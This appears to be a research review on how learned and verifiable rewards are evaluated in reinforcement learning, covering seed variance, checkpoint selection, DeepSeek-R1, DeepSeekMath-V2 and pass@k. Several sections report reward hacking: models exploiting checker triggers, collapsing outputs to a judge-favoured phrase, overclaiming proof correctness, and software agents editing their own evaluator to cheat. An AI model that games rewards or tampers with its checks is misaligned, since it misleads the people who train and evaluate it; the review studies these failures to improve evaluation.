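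Most published designs train only one agent on each reward model (k = 1). For example, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) introduced SARA in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, a method that learns what people's preferred clips have in common and rewards an agent for behaving similarly. They used eight seeds, each with one reward model and one agent trained on it, so the spread across seeds mixes variation between reward models with variation between agent training runs.

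All eight reward models also learned from the same labels, between 100 and 500 pairs of clips per dataset. Labels from other people, or for other clips, might have produced a different reward. This adds a third term to the variance, which more seeds cannot reduce. Measuring it would require several sets of labels.

A single run with human labels, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, has no measured spread, so its spread can at best be estimated from the runs with simulated labels. The robot tasks had five simulated runs each, so the human run would have to differ from their average by about three standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The Atari games had three each, which raises the required difference to about five standard deviations.

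### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during training. Some papers report the best checkpoint instead of the last, and this raises the score even if the agent never improves. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 70 and each evaluation misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. With eight runs, the expected published scores are:

| Reported score | Expected value |
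|---|---|
| Last evaluation, averaged over runs | 70 |
| Best of ten evaluations in each run, then averaged | 85 |
| Averaged over runs at each of ten evaluations, then the best | 75 |
| The same, with each evaluation replaced by the mean of eight | 72 |

Agarwal and colleagues found this bias in a published comparison. The paper on CURL, an Atari 100k algorithm, reported the best of ten evaluations during training and concluded that CURL beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

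Rajaram and colleagues use a version of the last rule in the table, which they credit to Hejna and colleagues. They run ten test episodes every five epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training updates) and take a running mean of the last eight evaluations. They then average this running mean over the eight seeds and report the highest value of that average. They warn that past papers either left out such details or used a maximum that can inflate scores.

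Their rule removes most of the luck, and they apply it to every method, including the agent trained on the true reward. But it still picks the point in training when the true score was highest. A developer without a true reward couldn't do that, and would get a lower score if over-optimisation set in later. The rule also favours methods whose scores fluctuate during training over steadier ones with the same final performance.

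### Tuning on the hidden reward

The true reward can leak in if researchers choose the learning rates, network sizes, reward-term weights and other settings whose agents earn the highest true score. The same can happen in a search for reward code.

SARA's reward originally had two terms, one for similarity to the preferred clips and one for difference from the rejected clips. Rajaram and colleagues tuned the weights and dropped the second term. The true returns they report for four weightings on one Hopper dataset range only from 83.9 to 84.7, so tuning the weights on the true return would have gained little there. The danger of inflating results this way is greater when a method is sensitive to its settings or the search covers many of them.

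Even a setting that does nothing can appear to help. The paper on SUNRISE, another Atari 100k algorithm, reports results for the best of eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER, using a dummy setting with no effect, they reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage over DER. If eight settings are equally good and each gets three runs, the highest average will typically exceed the true mean by 0.8 times the standard deviation of a single run. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) points out that the best setting observed in a search may not be the best one when averaged over many seeds.

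### Weak baselines

The more carefully researchers tune a new method, the more misleading the comparison is if they neglect the baseline. Henderson and colleagues tested how much a baseline's performance can drop because of choices that papers often don't report. They ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. They also found that using a larger policy network, with no other changes, reduced PPO's average return on Hopper from 2,790 to 61. They recommend checking that a baseline at least matches its originally published performance.

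The scale of the reward also affects performance. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when Henderson and colleagues multiplied every reward by less than 0.01, although rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged. A learned reward has its own scale, so an agent trained on it may do better or worse than one trained on the true reward because of scale alone. Rescaling both rewards to the same spread before training would reduce this effect.

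### Runs and error bars in recent papers

Six papers discussed above, all from 2025 or 2026, report averages over a known number of runs for agents trained on preferences or ratings in simulated tasks. They are a convenience sample, included for their methods or results, so they can't show how common each practice is in the field. The last column gives the difference between two methods, in standard deviations, that a comparison on one task would detect 80% of the time.

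| Runs per result | Papers | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | PBRR | 3.0 |
| 5 | PRIMT, R4, VOTP, the study of label mistakes by Li and colleagues | 2.0 |
| 8 | SARA | 1.5 |

The scores aren't always comparable, because the R4 paper lists final returns while the SARA paper lists the best smoothed checkpoint. Error bars also differ in meaning. Li and colleagues call theirs standard deviations in the text but standard errors in a caption to their learning curves. With five runs, a standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error.

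SARA's error bars combine differences between seeds with differences between test episodes of the same agent. On one Hopper dataset, the agent trained on the true reward scored 80.8 ± 44.5. The standard error of the average would be about 16 if all of that variation came from differences between seeds, and about 2 if it all came from differences between the 640 test episodes. The published error bar doesn't show which value is closer.

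Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether SARA beats three other methods across tasks. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly favor one method. The test covered 24 results, from six datasets at four label error rates each, and gave p-values of 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001.

But four results from the same dataset aren't independent, because they share the recordings and most of the labels. Averaging over the mistake rates leaves six differences per comparison, and the same test gives p-values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06. With six datasets, the test can't give a p-value below 0.03 even if one method wins on all of them. SARA's average advantage is unchanged, at 5 to 15 points depending on the competitor, but the evidence that it would carry over to a new dataset is weaker than the published p-values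 suggest. The test leaves out two datasets from a simulated robot hand, which the researchers moved to a supplement because the scores varied widely and most methods did about equally well.

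## What do claims about language-model agents rest on?

Developers of large language models can rarely afford the repeated runs that a statistical comparison needs. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model cost $294,000, excluding the cost of the pretrained model it started from. Five runs would have cost about $1.5 million. Claims about such models therefore often rest on a single run, which may combine several rewards. Readers can judge what a learned reward contributed only if they know which parts of the training used it.

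### Three kinds of reward

Preference models learn from comparisons between two answers, much as the reward models in the Atari experiments learned from pairs of clips. Learned graders judge whether work meets a standard, such as whether a proof is correct, a story satisfies a rubric (a written list of criteria) or an agent's recorded actions completed its task. Verifiable rewards come from fixed checks.

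A fixed check can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. Many of these mistakes are trivial, such as rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

Learned graders more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In the theory of noisy checkers described earlier, learning speed is proportional to one minus the sum of the two error rates. This is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge, so a model would learn a little over half as fast from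 the judge.

The theory assumes that errors are random, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random errors mostly slow training without changing final performance. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Learned graders have many triggers that a model can exploit. In another study, a model was trained on a judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

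### Why DeepSeek-R1 used fixed checks for reasoning

Guo and colleagues first trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without a learned reward. A program compared its mathematical answers with the known ones, ran its code against test cases, and checked that it had put its reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

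They said they avoided neural reward models on these tasks because, in their experience, models learned to exploit such rewards during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to close the loopholes would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the whole process.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To produce the final model, R1, the researchers went back to the pretrained model and added example conversations, a reward for sticking to one language and, near the end, two learned rewards. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged every pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and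 matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't favour answers for being long.

The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and the learned rewards were used only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues kept this period short because they had seen over-optimisation. When they trained on the helpfulness model, its reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also suggests that preference rewards are feasible only once earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. The R1 experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the researchers didn't try the rewards in another order.

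The scores before and after the last stage are:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a model judges the answers) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a model judges the answers) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The preference rewards probably produced the largest gains in the model-judged tests, but the stage also included fixed checks, and there is no matching run without the learned rewards. The ArenaHard gain is also weaker evidence because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward and the test used similar judging instructions. Votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, are better evidence. R1 shared first place there in January 2025 in a ranking that adjusts for style. This shows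 that people liked the finished model, but not how much the last 400 steps contributed.

Guo and colleagues left open the problem of finding a reliable reward for tasks such as writing. They had none, so they relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### A grader for proofs

Mathematical proofs are another task without a simple check, and DeepSeek returned to learned graders for them in late 2025. Shao and colleagues, in their work on DeepSeekMath-V2, collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs from 0 to 1, and the grader learned to match their scores by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

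$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's. If the expert gives 0.5 and the grader gives 1, the grader earns 0.5.

Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof a 0 gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To fix this, mathematicians also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained another model on those scores to check whether the flaws were real. They then multiplied the grader's score reward by this checker's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the checker's ratings were also part of the reward, so some of this rise could be over-optimisation.

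Training the proof writer took one more idea. The researchers noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here R_Y is the grader's score for the proof, R_score is high if the writer's own score matches it, and R_meta is the checker's rating of the writer's self-analysis. A badly formatted answer earns nothing. These are the highest rewards the writer can get:

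| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer can earn a reward of up to 0.24 for admitting that a worthless proof is worthless. It could therefore raise its average reward considerably by no longer overclaiming, without writing better proofs. This is another reason not to judge an agent by its learned reward.

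A better writer also makes mistakes that are harder to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the grader on new proofs, which they labelled as follows:

1. The grader analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the checker examines that analysis several times, and a majority vote decides whether the flaw is real.
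3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to a mathematician or are thrown away.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' labels, but they give no figure. Repeating the analysis reduces random oversights but helps much less with mistakes of a type the model never notices. Even different models share many errors. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

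### Who marked the proofs, and what did search add?

DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. It also earned partial credit for a fifth problem from the Chinese olympiad. Because mathematicians marked the proofs, these results are strong evidence that the finished system can write correct proofs. However, the markers were not the competitions' official judges, and Shao and colleagues don't describe them as independent or blinded.

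The comparison with other systems is less reliable on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. DeepSeek's experts marked its proofs, while the other systems' scores came from the benchmark's creators. Both groups used the same guidelines, but the gap in scores would change if one marked more strictly than the other.

The competition scores came from a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 initial proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each later round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a new proof for each of the 512 pairs. After 16 such rounds, it could have written 64 + 16 × 512 = 8,256 proofs for one problem. Analysing each of them 64 times would produce more than 500,000 analyses.

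There is no competition score for a single attempt, so we can't tell how many of the 20 solved problems needed the search. A smaller experiment, on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, gives some idea of the search's value. Letting the model revise a proof up to seven times improved the average score considerably, and the proofs it rated highest were much better than its average proof. However, the grader supplied the scores in this experiment.

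The learned grader still matters when the model uses search, because the grader's training lets the model choose among thousands of proofs. On the competition problems, the model apparently chose well. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and where the model failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its own work. But Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model on another reward, so we don't know how much the grader contributed. Fixed checks can also support results at this level. Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in a formal language that a program can verify, also solved five of the six IMO problems.

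### Learned and fixed checks on the same task

The effect of the reward is easier to see when researchers train the same model with each kind of reward, as in an experiment in mathematics that Gupta and Joshi describe. A rule-based checker lowered final performance by rejecting correct answers. A fine-tuned language model used as the grader did more damage, because from about step 450 its rewards kept rising while the true score fell. A version of this grader that produced only a score, without first writing out an assessment, resisted exploitation.

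In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. They used unit tests as the reward and flipped the results for every attempt in some randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of the groups affected, performance stayed within one percentage point of training on the unaltered tests, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They also used language models as graders in place of the tests. A learned grader can evidently work for code if it is good enough, since Gupta and Joshi report that training reached a score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader but stalled at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

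Writing these programs is much simpler than the work of a software agent, which reads a large codebase, edits several files and runs commands. For such agents, even the fixed check is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Some agents can also edit the program that evaluates them. In one experiment, a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. If researchers trained one software agent with a learned grader and another with unit tests, then scored both with those same tests, the result would favour the second agent. A fair comparison needs stricter tests that neither agent trained on, or programmers who review the patches.

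The same problem affects formal checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with software that can prove code meets its specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The study warns that this measures success with the checking software, not necessarily progress on the original tasks. A program can pass the checker even if its specification doesn't describe the intended task.

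Rubric-based rewards are meant for tasks with no fixed way to check an answer, so there is usually no verifiable reward to compare them with. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on such tasks, including fiction, with rewards based on rubrics and pairwise comparisons. The trained model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The method seems to work better with larger models, but a win rate against the starting version doesn't show whether either version writes well. Applying a rubric to problems with a hidden answer key would allow a comparison with a verifiable reward, though a rubric that works for mathematics might fail for fiction.

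### Efficient recipes can have a lower ceiling

Developers also want to know how far a reward can take a model before they pay for the full run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time on this question. They modelled performance R after an amount of computation C as

$$R(C)=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

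where r₀ is the score before training. A is the ceiling, the score that unlimited training would approach. C_mid is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Efficiency therefore depends on C_mid and B, while the best possible final performance depends only on A.

Two of their runs show why this matters. One limited the model's output to about 14,000 tokens per problem and the other to about 32,000. The fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours for the shorter limit, and A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272 for the longer one. If both start from a score of 0.35 (an assumed value), the formula gives:

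| GPU-hours | Shorter limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.554 | 0.402 |
| 10,000 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| 20,000 | 0.605 | 0.570 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| Unlimited | 0.610 | 0.645 |

The shorter token limit looks far better at 10,000 hours but no longer leads by 50,000. Short answers take less compute to generate, so the model gets more practice per hour, but some problems probably can't be solved in so few tokens. The ranking changes only because performance under the shorter limit levels off sooner, whereas in over-optimisation performance falls. Larger training batches had a similar effect, with slower progress at first but better final performance.

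Khatri and colleagues combined the choices that scaled best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted performance up to 100,000. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The 0.035 gap in the table exceeds that margin, though three runs are few for estimating it.

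Other researchers have found the ceiling harder to measure. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not determine it within its computing budget and modelled only the rising part of the curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the curve to the cumulative share of theorems solved and found that the estimated ceiling changed little when some of the data were left out. It still advises against relying on the fit alone, because nobody can observe performance after unlimited training.

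ScaleRL used only verifiable rewards. Software checked mathematical answers or ran unit tests, and the model earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The curves describe the model's pass rate on problems held out from training. Khatri and colleagues leave learned graders to future work, and there appears to be no published fit of this curve to models trained on a learned reward. The formula can only rise towards its ceiling, but the true score under a learned reward may rise and then fall, so a curve fitted before the peak could predict a ceiling that the model never reaches. The over-optimisation curves by Gao and colleagues allow for a fall, but they plot score against distance from the starting policy, not computing time.

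### New ability or better odds?

Even a large gain from a reliable reward leaves open what the model has learned. Training might give it new ways to solve problems, or it might only make good answers that it already produced occasionally more likely. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is its chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

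$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

where the expectation averages over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k shows which problems are within reach at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | Almost 100% |
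| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's accuracy and made one problem unsolvable.

Two studies from 2025 started the dispute. Yue and colleagues found that trained models had higher pass@1 than their starting versions but lower pass@k for large k, which suggests that training narrows what a model can do. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for about 2,000 steps with a method called ProRL and reported that it found solutions the original model could not.

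Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training could either lower or raise pass@1,024 in the same models. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, the model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on a programming benchmark.

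They also had a language model sort the Qwen model's solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

That 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies. If the original model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, all 16 samples would miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changes in how often a model uses its existing strategies can alone explain both rises and falls in pass@k. But their theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show that training never adds one. They also trained their models for only 200 steps, so it's still unclear whether much longer training would let the models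 solve a wider range of math problems.

The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that reinforcement learning often concentrates a model on strategies it already had and can bring rarely solved problems within practical reach. This matters even if no strategy is new, because someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer, not 1,024 answers that include a correct one. The correct answer also has to be identified, so on tasks without a fixed check, a high pass@1,024 is of little use unless a person or a learned grader can find it.

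### What a model's score can show

A published score supports a claim about learned rewards only if the developer explains where in training it used those rewards. Some developers don't explain this. Khatri and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models. The scores of those models are therefore evidence about complete systems, which might have been trained on any mixture of the three kinds of reward.

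Other reports explain their rewards but not how much each one contributed. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on an 8-billion-parameter model, describes filtering out problems that had become too easy and warns that poor data or checkers make training level off at a "noise floor". It says checkers matter more as a model nears the top of a benchmark, since a crude checker is good enough while most answers are still wrong. This advice is useful for verifiable rewards but doesn't show what a learned reward would have added.

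The same standard applies to the scores of the largest models of 2026. A high score on a mathematics or programming benchmark may come from pretraining, fixed checks or search at test time, even if a preference model made the answers more pleasant to read. To show that the learned reward raised the score, a developer would have to continue training from the same checkpoint with and without it, then compare the two models using the same amount of computation at test time. For R1, this would have meant repeating only the last 400 steps without the learned reward, at a fraction of the $82,000 that Guo and colleagues estimate all of R1's training cost after R1-Zero and data preparation.
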